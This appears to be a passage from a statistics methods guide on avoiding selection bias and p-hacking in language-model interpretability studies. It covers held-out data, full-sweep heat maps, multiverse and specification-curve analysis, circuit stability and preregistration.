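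Choosing the concepts can also inflate a success rate. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the researchers tuned the layer and strength on 1,000 common words, then kept the 300 concepts on which the model was most accurate. They used only calibration data for this, so luck in those trials doesn't inflate the later results. But a success rate on the 300 concepts doesn't estimate the rate for common words in general, because the concepts were selected for the model's accuracy on them.

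### Using held-out data more than once

Held-out data lose their value if the team keeps using them to choose a setting. Suppose a team measures its chosen setting on 50 held-out concepts, dislikes the score, changes the prompt and measures again on the same concepts. If it tries ten prompts this way and reports the best score, it has run a second sweep. With a true rate of 10% for every prompt and independent scores, the best score would average 16.9%, as in the first row of the earlier table.

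Even very limited feedback can leak the answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows only ranks. Someone with two accounts makes small changes to one account's submission and checks whether it overtakes the other account's. They keep the changes that help, and can eventually reach a perfect score without building a better model.

Honest researchers can leak information in the same way. *Regimes* (2026) describes an automated loop that proposes changes to an AI system and keeps those that pass a held-out check. In its early runs, the held-out gains were 3 and 4 percentage points, while one gain on the development data reached 18, so the check removed a lot of exaggeration. But each new proposal builds on changes that already passed, so the loop reuses the same held-out questions for a series of related decisions, which *Regimes*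 acknowledges can increase false positives.

A team that expects to revise its method should divide its data into three sets: one for development, one for repeated checks and one that it opens only at the end. The search record should list every time someone looks at the second set. If the team changes anything after opening the third set, it needs new data for another final test.

### A case where selection made little difference

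*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting a concept in a model's activations with directions for steering the model towards it. Sadeghi and Becker planned to use a layer about 44% of the way through each of three models, then checked this choice against nine other depths. For truthfulness and sentiment, they initially picked the best of six probe directions at each layer and reported its score on the same data they had used to pick it.

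They then picked the direction on one held-out split and measured it on another. The planned layer was still within 0.006 of the best layer in every case, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best layer changed in only one of six combinations of model and concept. There was little opportunity for selection bias here because they chose from only six directions, each split had hundreds of examples, and the differences between most layers were small.

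*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found somewhat larger changes when retesting the chosen layers of 12 models. Scores fell in nine of the models. The average absolute change was 4.3%, and the largest was 14.1%. The ranking of model families stayed the same.

Sadeghi and Becker's steering results also show a limit of testing on held-out data. For sentiment, a direction chosen on one split steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the standard direction on the other split, so luck doesn't explain the gain. But when the researchers used matching texts to find the directions and to steer, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Both splits came from the same set-up, so testing on the held-out split couldn't reveal that the gain depended on that set-up.

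### Giving the baseline as many tries

A baseline must get as many tries as the method. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a study of aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage. The researchers added noise to a model's weights and compared its mistakes in naming pictures with those of 278 stroke patients. They sorted the responses into seven categories, such as correct answers and invented words, and counted a match as good if the totals were similar in at least six.

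The search covered 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and share of units damaged, each with 50 random seeds. For 97.8% of patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs was a good match. A single randomly chosen combination matched 13.4% of patients, and the best of five random choices matched 34.9%.

The paper's significance tests nevertheless compare the 97.8% with the one-try baseline. The tiny p-values therefore show that searching 200,000 runs works better than choosing one at random, which was almost certain already. When the researchers kept each patient's best combination but used its median result across seeds, the match rate fell to 55.8%. That figure is still somewhat optimistic, because they chose the combination for its good match.

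One of the paper's comparisons gives the damaged model and a set of artificial error profiles five tries each. The researchers built the artificial profiles to keep the typical number of errors in each category but not the way the categories vary together. The best of five artificial profiles matched 25.8% of patients, compared with 34.9% for the best of five runs of the damaged model. This is reasonable evidence that the damaged model captures something about how errors occur together. But with 200,000 tries, the artificial profiles might match nearly everyone too. A stronger test would choose a combination using half of a patient's answers and check whether it predicts the other half.

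Robbani handled a similar problem better by adding a control. Searching 1,024 attention heads might beat searching 33 layers just because there are more heads, or because each head has fewer dimensions. To check for this, Robbani also searched 1,024 random projections of the layers' activations, each with as many dimensions as a head, and used the same selection and held-out measurement for heads, layers and projections. Heads did best for five of the six types of group. For religion and party, the held-out correlation was 0.44 for heads and 0.18 for random projections. For education and income, the difference was small, with 0.54 for heads and 0.49 for random projections.

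Methods being compared should get equal search even when every score comes from held-out data. Held-out data removes the inflation from lucky scores, but a method that gets more tries is still more likely to find a truly good setting. In the example sweep, the team should test random vectors at the same 100 settings as concept vectors and use the best setting for each kind. Unequal search also affects comparisons between developers. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 versions privately raised a developer's best Chatbot Arena score by about 50 points, and a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one that submitted only once.

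### When it is right to report the best setting

Some claims are about what a model can do under favourable conditions. For example, a safety researcher testing whether a model can be made to give dangerous help should look for the most effective prompt, because an attacker will do the same. An average over ineffective prompts would understate the risk.

In a less alarming example, Rubin and colleagues altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. At the same strength, the model was right 37.7% of the time when the change was at layer 6 and 89.6% when it was at layer 0. A team that tested only layer 6 would have badly underestimated what the model could report. Choosing the setting on two seeds and testing it on the third gave layer 0 and the same strength every time, so the choice was stable, at least for the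 19 concepts and random vectors in the study.

The team should still measure the best setting on held-out data, and report how many settings it tried and how the others performed. "We found a setting where the model succeeds on 40% of new concepts" is a clear claim about what the team could elicit. It doesn't mean the model succeeds 40% of the time in ordinary use, and 40% isn't an upper limit, since a setting outside the sweep might work better.

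## Showing how the result varies over the whole search

A held-out score shows how well the chosen setting works, but not whether the capability appears across half the sweep or only at one combination of layer, strength and prompt. These two results support different claims and suggest different explanations, so readers need the score at every setting.

### Drawing the full grid

For the example sweep, the clearest display is a pair of *heat maps*, one for each prompt. Each map has a row for every layer and a column for every strength, with each cell coloured by its score. The team should also print the counts, because 2 out of 10 and 10 out of 50 get the same colour but are not equally strong evidence. Both maps need the same colour scale, or a best score of 3 on one can look as bright as a best score of 30 on the other.

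The team should leave untested settings blank instead of colouring them as zeros. A second pair of maps can show the share of garbled outputs, since a low score at high strength may only mean that the model could no longer write coherent sentences. A third pair can show the same sweep with random vectors.

A useful summary compares the share of settings that reach some threshold with the share expected by chance (about 2% for a threshold of 4 out of 50). But the share depends on the range of settings the team searched. If 30 of 100 settings pass and the team adds 100 more at strengths too weak to do anything, the share falls from 30% to about 15%, although the model hasn't changed.

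Separate maps for each prompt show how much the result depends on wording. If only prompt A works, the claim should name prompt A. If both prompts work but the best layer is 20 for one and 17 for the other, the team has good evidence of the capability but weak evidence about its location. With more wordings, the team can list each one's score at the same fixed setting and its best score across all settings, because some wordings may only need a different strength.

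### Broad regions and isolated peaks

Suppose two teams run the example sweep on different models. The table shows their scores out of 50 at strength 4 with prompt A.

| Layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The maximum test uses only the best score, so it can't distinguish these patterns if that score is 6 in both sweeps. But the second result is more suspicious. Each layer of a language model adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so injecting a vector at layer 21 usually has much the same effect as injecting it at layer 20. An effect that vanishes one layer away in both directions could easily be luck, or a mistake in a single run, such as loading the wrong concept list.

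The isolated peak could still be real. If the team tried strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the injection is too weak below 3 and produces gibberish above 6, strength 4 is the only one tried that can work. The team can check by trying strengths 3 and 5 at layer 20, and by testing the original setting on 200 new concepts. A true rate of 12% would give about 24 right answers, compared with 4 by chance.

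A broad region can also be due to luck. If the model gives nearly the same answers at layers 19 to 22, the scores of 5, 6, 5 and 4 may be one lucky result that appears four times.

### Why settings are not independent observations

How strongly the number of successful settings supports a capability claim depends on how independent the settings are. Suppose 10 of the 100 settings score at least 4 out of 50. If the settings were independent and the model lacked the capability, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 50,000. But if the sweep consisted of ten groups of ten identical settings, a single group scoring that high by luck would account for all 10 successes, and the chance would be about 16%.

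An ordinary test that compares the 50 settings for prompt A with the 50 for prompt B makes the same mistake. The team chose the settings to form a grid rather than drawing them at random from a population. The team could make the p-value as small as it liked by adding more strengths, such as 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, even though they would provide almost no new information.

The team can get a valid p-value for the whole pattern by shuffling the concepts as in the maximum test, but recording how many settings score at least 4 in each shuffled sweep instead of the best score. If 30 of 999 shuffled sweeps have at least 10 such settings, p is 31/1,000, or 0.031.

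### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Psychologists developed similar displays for choices about how to analyse data. Steegen and colleagues proposed the *multiverse analysis* in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). Researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. Their example was a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and those in relationships. The original analysis of the first study gave p = 0.012. They listed other reasonable ways to define fertile days, classify relationships and exclude participants, which made 120 versions of the analysis, and only 7 of these gave a significant result.

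Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a way to draw the results and test them together. Each version of the analysis is a *specification*, and the method has three steps:

1. List every decision the analysis requires and the reasonable options for each. Form all the combinations, then drop any that are invalid or nearly duplicate another. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are the same choice for practical purposes.
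2. Run every remaining specification and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. Under each estimate, mark the choices that produced it, so that readers can see which choices go with high or low results. If there are too many specifications, run a random sample of a few thousand.
3. Shuffle the data to remove any real effect, rerun all the specifications, and repeat. Compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

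"Specification Curve Analysis" tests a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 of the estimates were statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the names among the hurricanes, 425 of 500 shuffled datasets had at least 37 significant results (p = 0.85).

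Nearly 99% of the specifications estimated more deaths for feminine names, but the specifications overlap so much that they often agreed almost as completely on the shuffled datasets. The p-value for this agreement was 0.156.

Another claim had much stronger support. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often. This difference was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and p was below 0.002.

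The joint test can also be valid when the individual tests aren't. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) deliberately ran a regression on simulated data that violated its assumptions. The individual tests produced false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint test's false positive rate stayed at or slightly above 5%. According to HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide to the method, the published version can test the median effect, the share of significant results in the predicted direction or the average z-score.

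A team running a sweep has to choose a statistic that fits its claim. The median suits a claim that a capability is widespread across settings, but it would miss a capability that appears at only one. The median in the second model's row above is 1, the value expected by chance.

The team should also separate two kinds of choice. Layer and strength change what happens to the model, so the results should vary with them. The grading prompt and the rule for garbled outputs change only how the team scores the answers, and a sound finding shouldn't depend much on them. With two grading prompts and two rules, the team can draw the heat maps for all four combinations and check whether the same region stands out in each.

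### Thousands of circuits for one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied multiverse analysis to circuits. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them (edges) that is supposed to reproduce a behaviour of the whole model. Researchers typically find one by running the model on normal and altered prompts, scoring each edge by how much it affects the difference in output, and keeping the highest-scoring edges.

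The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and a provider might offer a circuit as that explanation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same explanation, using GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. The model's task was to identify who receives something in a sentence. For example, after "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave a book to", the answer is "Anna".

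Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven choices, using only options from published software. The last column shows how often two analysts would still disagree if they made that one choice the same way.

| Choice | Options | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch off the rest of the network | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to score the edges | 7 | 70.2% |
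| Cutoff for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

One way of scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the cutoff. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit that did, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour happens and how large the circuit is. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of specifications, and the highest rate possible with the nine statements that occurred is about 89%.

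| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the network. But most of the distributed circuits in the table are in early layers and most of the sparse ones are in late layers, so much of the disagreement about location may come from disagreement about how many edges to keep.

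Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs, above the 20% limit that Mahale had set in advance. This figure depends heavily on which sizes were common, and almost nine-tenths of the pairs were of circuits with either 10 or 10,000 edges. With size kept in the statement, 27.5% of same-size pairs differed. Mahale breaks down this second figure by size, reporting that 45% of pairs differed at 10 edges and none at 10,000.

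### How pooling reversed a comparison

Circuit size also distorted the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random circuits with the same numbers of edges as the discovered ones and converted them into statements the same way.

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits that differ | Random circuits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs with equal numbers of edges | 27.5% | 42.3% |
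| 10 edges each | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 edges each | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 edges each | 0% | 0% |

Over all pairs, the random circuits look more stable than the discovered ones because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the network's components, so it always produces the same statement. About 45% of the circuits were that large. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable on average.

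The circuits were not more stable than random ones at every size. At 1,000 edges, the random circuits agreed perfectly because each included a bit of everything, so agreement alone does not show that an explanation is informative. The same problem can arise in a steering sweep, where the highest strengths may turn every answer into gibberish. Those settings will agree perfectly, so the team should compare results within each strength before pooling them.

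Circuits with different edges may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one set of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

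Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* don't behave alike. Their right and wrong answers matched at only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time. Choosing between the two names at random would presumably give 50%, and circuits that are guessing have no mechanism to agree on. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, mainly because both circuits in a pair usually got the answer right.

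The study covers one small model and one task. It also samples the choices unevenly, because one of the four metrics excluded almost no circuits and so accounts for 52% of those that remained. The study is good evidence that a single circuit can't be taken as *the* explanation of this behaviour, but the 73.2% shouldn't be read as a general rate for interpretability research.

### How much circuits change with the data

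Analysts who agree on every choice can still get different circuits from different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this on three tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

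They resampled the prompts 100 times, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, which means two circuits with 100 edges each would share about 72. Generating new datasets or paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, about 0.8.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured an edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the fast approximations that researchers normally use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

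Changing the method sometimes produced almost separate circuits. On one task, two circuits shared only 3 edges, and the index between them was 0.086. But one had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index could have been at most 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. As in Mahale's study, a difference in size accounts for part of the apparent disagreement.

Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average index over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if that average is above 0.8. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention, because the edges that seemed important changed with the amount of noise added to the input.

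A better method can remove some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the method scores edges, which made circuits at least as stable as before across resampled prompts. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), 40 runs of another method on image classes gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. Those runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show that the circuits would stay similar under a different choice of method.

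Prompt wording may be a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, and the sentence templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues found much more stability under paraphrase, but they averaged over many prompts before choosing edges and did not paraphrase the grammar task. Averaging over templates can produce one stable circuit even if the model handles each template differently, so researchers should also report results for each template.

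### When poor choices outnumber good ones

The main objection to a multiverse is that it gives bad analyses as much weight as good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that the bad ones can quickly outnumber the good. Suppose an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 3%, uses the better option throughout, so a median over all 32 could hide a real effect.

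*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) uses research on whether union members earn more as an example. Researchers should adjust for occupation if they think it influences both union membership and pay. They should not adjust for it if they think joining a union changes a person's occupation, and pay through it, because the adjustment would remove part of the effect. When Okubo pooled every combination of adjustments, one in five gave a negative estimate, so the finding that union members earn more looked fragile. But the estimate was positive and significant under each of six causal theories that the data could test.

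Some findings remain weak even when the analyses are sorted this way. Okubo also separated the hurricane analyses by causal theory, and the effect was weak under every theory.

Researchers often disagree about which analyses are good. Okubo describes a dispute over a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications. Auspurg proposed rules that left only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications for one of its questions. Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran the multiverse, replied that researchers disagree about which choices are justified, and that narrowing the set can exclude by assumption the uncertainty the multiverse was meant to reveal. Large multiverses are also hard to interpret. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that current displays don't show readers which specifications matter.

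Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting decisions before combining them. If the options are equivalent, they belong in one multiverse. If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it and leave out the others. If it is unclear whether the options are equivalent, researchers should treat the multiverse as exploratory. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, suggest asking whether each combination of options could pass peer review if it were the only analysis in the paper. They test combinations because two options that are reasonable separately can be unreasonable together.

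In the example sweep, strength 8 might work at layer 25, where activations are larger, but produce gibberish at layer 16. Before scoring any answers, the team can set a rule to exclude settings like this, such as excluding any where the model fails more than 10% of simple unrelated questions. It should still show the excluded settings on the heat map, in grey and with their scores, so that readers can check whether the rule changed the result.

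## Writing a preregistration for a model study

A team can preregister a model study by writing down its claim, comparisons, test and sample size before it runs the test that decides the claim. In medicine and psychology, researchers can register before recruiting anyone, so the data don't exist yet. In a model study, the team usually has the model already, so it could try many settings in secret and then register the best one as a prediction. A preregistration for a model study is therefore convincing only if something in the deciding test is new to the team, such as the concepts, the prompts or the model itself.

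### Separating exploration from the deciding test

The team can explore without a preregistration, but it needs a clear stopping point. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) suggests registering twice. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the outcome they want to predict, the data and the measure of success. After choosing a final model, but before opening the test data, they register that model and any changes to the first plan. They also state whether they have already seen the test data. For a sweep, the team would first register the claim, the grid of settings and the scoring, then register the chosen setting before seeing the held-out concepts.

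The first registration matters because how researchers frame a problem can determine the result. Hofman and colleagues describe a model that predicts how widely people share social media posts. It is almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 reposts, mainly because few posts do. But when it predicts the number of reposts, it accounts for only about 35% of the variation.

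In the plan, the team should also disclose its earlier exploration, which it can take from its search record. Researchers using the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) report how many prompt versions they tried and which models they tested.

There are four main ways to make the commitment, and a team can combine them.

| Form | What it adds | What a team could still do | Main cost |
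|---|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | Readers can compare the paper with the plan | Run the test in secret first | A few hours of writing |
| Registered report | Reviewers can fix the design, and the journal publishes any result | Run the test in secret first, though with less reason to | Waiting for reviewers |
| Held-out concepts kept by a third party | The team can't tune its method on the test concepts | Drop the study if it fails, unless the plan is public | Finding a trusted outsider |
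| Test on a model not yet released | Nobody can tune the method on that model | Choose a method that produces false results on many models | Waiting, and a failure that is harder to interpret |

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) sets the date on a plan when it is registered. Many AI researchers instead save the plan in a code repository with the version-control program git, which Hofman and colleagues suggest as a lightweight option. But anyone who saves a file in git can set its date, so the date proves little unless the repository was public at the time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives stronger evidence because its plan is on OSF, along with a code, computed from the file, that would change if anyone edited the file.

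Software can also restrict access to the test data. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the code opened the later test sets only if the researchers had committed the plan and left it unmodified. This prevents accidental peeking, but people who control the computer can bypass the check. A team without a trusted outsider can use a future public random number, such as next week's lottery draw, to pick the test concepts from a long list, so that nobody can know the selection when the team registers its plan.

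### A sample plan

The plan below is for the team from the example sweep. The last column marks the items without which the team could again search many settings and report the best result.

| Item | What the plan fixes | Does omitting it let the search back in? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model names injected concepts more often than chance, for common concrete nouns | **Yes.** The team could claim whatever succeeded |
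| Model | One model, identified by its exact version and numerical precision | **Yes.** It could try several and report one |
| Vector extraction | Activations at the last token of "Tell me about [word]", minus the average for 100 listed words, without rescaling | **Yes.** It could try several recipes |
| Permitted settings | Layers 16 to 25, strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, prompts A and B | No, if the test uses one setting on new concepts |
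| Choosing a setting | Test all 100 settings on 50 development concepts. Take the layer and strength with the highest total over both prompts. Ties go to the weaker strength, then the earlier layer | Only if the team doesn't register its choice before the test |
| Held-out concepts and prompts | 400 new nouns from a named list, picked by a future public random number. Five new wordings from an outsider, each with 80 concepts assigned at random | **Yes.** It could tune on the test |
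| Grading | A named grader and its full prompt. The grader sees the answer and all 400 concepts, and picks one or none | **Yes.** It could regrade until the score rose |
| Exclusions | None. Garbled answers and refusals count as failures | **Yes.** It could discard inconvenient answers |
| Primary score | The number of concepts named correctly out of 400, with one answer each | **Yes.** It could switch to another measure |
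| Shuffling scheme | Reassign the 400 concepts among the trials 9,999 times | **Yes.** It could pick the weakest comparison |
| Error rate | 5% for one test. The claim passes if p is at most 0.05 and the score is at least 14 | **Yes.** It could relax the threshold |
| Sample size | 400 trials | No, if the stopping rule fixes when to stop |
| Stopping rule | Run every trial once, without looking at early results. Repeat a trial only if the program crashes | **Yes.** It could stop at a lucky moment |
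| Deviations | Log each change with its date and reason. Report the planned result too where possible, and label later analyses exploratory | **Yes.** It could present a new analysis as planned |

The minimum score of 14 comes from the earlier two-stage plan, which also ended with a test on 400 new concepts.

The plan tests only whether the model names concepts. To claim that the model *notices* injections, the team would need to add the control trials described earlier and set a pass mark for each.

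Readers can't interpret "strength 4" without knowing how the vector was built and scaled. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the strength multiplies a vector with an average length of 4,664. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* first rescales the vector to length one, then multiplies it by the length of the activations it changes, so the same strength would produce a very different injection.

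Exclusions are harder to settle because researchers can reasonably disagree about them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) leaves out garbled and off-topic answers when calculating detection rates, since they reveal little about introspection. But strong injections produce more of these answers, so rates at high strengths come from fewer and more selected trials. A team can report the rate with and without these answers if it specifies in its plan which rate is primary.

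### What happened in registered interpretability studies

Sion (2026) gives an example of a careful plan in *Before the Choice*. A language model had to choose between two routes through a small network of states, and Sion tested whether its activations just before it answered contained information about the route it didn't choose. The plan allowed 408 probes, covering 17 depths, two sizes, four training settings and three random seeds. Sion chose among them on development data and opened the test data once. If fewer than 180 pairs of problems had been usable, the plan required a verdict of "insufficient" instead of a pass or fail.

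The hypothesis failed. The probe identified a state on the unchosen route in both problems of a pair 2.0% of the time. Random guessing would give about 2.8%, and a simple baseline that used the prompt's text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. Sion's later exploratory checks found that the probe couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so the negative result is weak evidence about the model. A positive control before registration could have revealed the problem.

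Sion avoided another mistake by simulating a follow-up test before collecting its data. Each pair of problems had the same two candidate answers, but the correct one switched between them. A guesser that always changes its answer from one problem to the next gets either both right or both wrong, so it gets both right 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from independent guesses. Sion therefore dropped the planned 25% threshold and compared accuracy on single problems with 50%. Accuracy was 52.1% (p = 0.18). Any team can run its planned analysis on simulated null data before registering the analysis.

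Other registered studies have had mixed results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* examines why language models write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. The researchers chose the layers using 1,000 cases, fixed their predictions and pass marks, and then tested the predictions on 2,253 new cases. They passed 23 of 29 checks. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists 14 predictions with the researchers' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had split results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of its prediction about the geometry of a model's features.

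These failures suggest that the plans constrained what the researchers could report, but they don't show how often registered predictions fail. Teams may have abandoned other registered studies without publishing them.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) usefully separates registered analyses from pilot and exploratory ones, and has another label for analyses that the researchers thought of later but whose interpretation they fixed before seeing the result. For near misses, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports both the failed test and the size of the trend.

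### Preregistering for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to rule out secret testing. Researchers develop their method on current models and register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the deciding test on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might list model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

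Their protocol is for research that uses language models to label data. They tested it on two tasks where any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. They assumed it had written none, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had changed their diet between the days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

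Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers and whether the model judged items one at a time or in batches. Some prompts were deliberately leading. The researchers counted a result as hacked if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also crossed the threshold on the next model.

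| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Share of all usable results below the threshold | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had produced hacked results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results, but with only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

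The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores. In the diary task, 76% of all results were below the threshold, so a configuration chosen at random would have failed on the next model about as often as a hacked one did. Most of the hacked diary results were probably luck, and a test on new diaries might also have shown this. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the score needed for statistical significance. In the peer-review task, hacked configurations carried over about twice as often as a random choice would have, so some of them probably biased several models.

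A researcher might try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that scored highest on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far. With either strategy, at least 60% of hacked results still failed to carry over. Among models from a single company, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these samples were small.

Waiting for a newer model without committing to a method would not have been enough. On Grok 4.20, five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration crossed the threshold, including four that had not on GPT 5.4, so someone free to search again would have found a new false result. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. To discourage this, AsPredicted, another registry, blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

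The protocol doesn't seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected this effect about as often as the original model did when it was retested on resampled diaries. The wait for an eligible model was also short. Someone registering on a random day from August 2025 to May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days.

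### When a real capability differs between models

In the diary experiment, the effect was in the diaries, so any competent model could detect it. A capability claim is about the model itself, so the next model may lack that capability.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports that, on one task, changing the activations along a single direction corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B. The same method changed almost nothing in Phi-4, although both models determine the sign at a similar depth. The paper attributes the difference to Phi-4 spreading this computation over about 15 layers. A team that developed the method on Llama and preregistered Phi-4 as its only test might have wrongly dismissed the Llama result as luck.

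The team should therefore register two tests, one on the original model with new concepts and another on the next eligible model.

| New concepts, original model | Next model | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Both models have the capability |
| Pass | Fail | The original model has it, but the evidence doesn't extend to the next one |
| Fail | Pass | The next model has it, but the claim about the original lacks support |
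| Fail | Fail | Neither claim has support, though a weak effect remains possible |

If the paper will report both claims, each test can keep its own 5% error rate, but if the team would announce success when either test passes, it has to correct for two tests.

Concept injection also requires access to the activations, so only models with public weights are eligible. The next model may have a different number of layers, in which case "layer 20, strength 4" won't transfer. The plan can therefore allow a new sweep on the development concepts, followed by one test on held-out concepts. It should also limit eligibility to models of similar size, since a much smaller model might fail for uninteresting reasons.

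### Earlier attempts in machine learning

According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), Martin Johnson first introduced this kind of preregistration at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s to make experiments on psychic powers more rigorous.

Preregistration reached language research much later. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. They wrote lists of preregistration questions for different kinds of study. For example, before analysing a system's errors, researchers would state which errors they expect and how they will choose outputs to examine. They also urged journals to offer registered reports, and knew of none in the field that did.

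Machine-learning researchers have tried registered reports at workshops. After a small computer-vision trial in 2019, a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 reviewed papers that had an experimental protocol but no results, and authors ran their experiments after acceptance. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers wanted to reward good questions and careful designs instead of record benchmark scores. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 completed papers.

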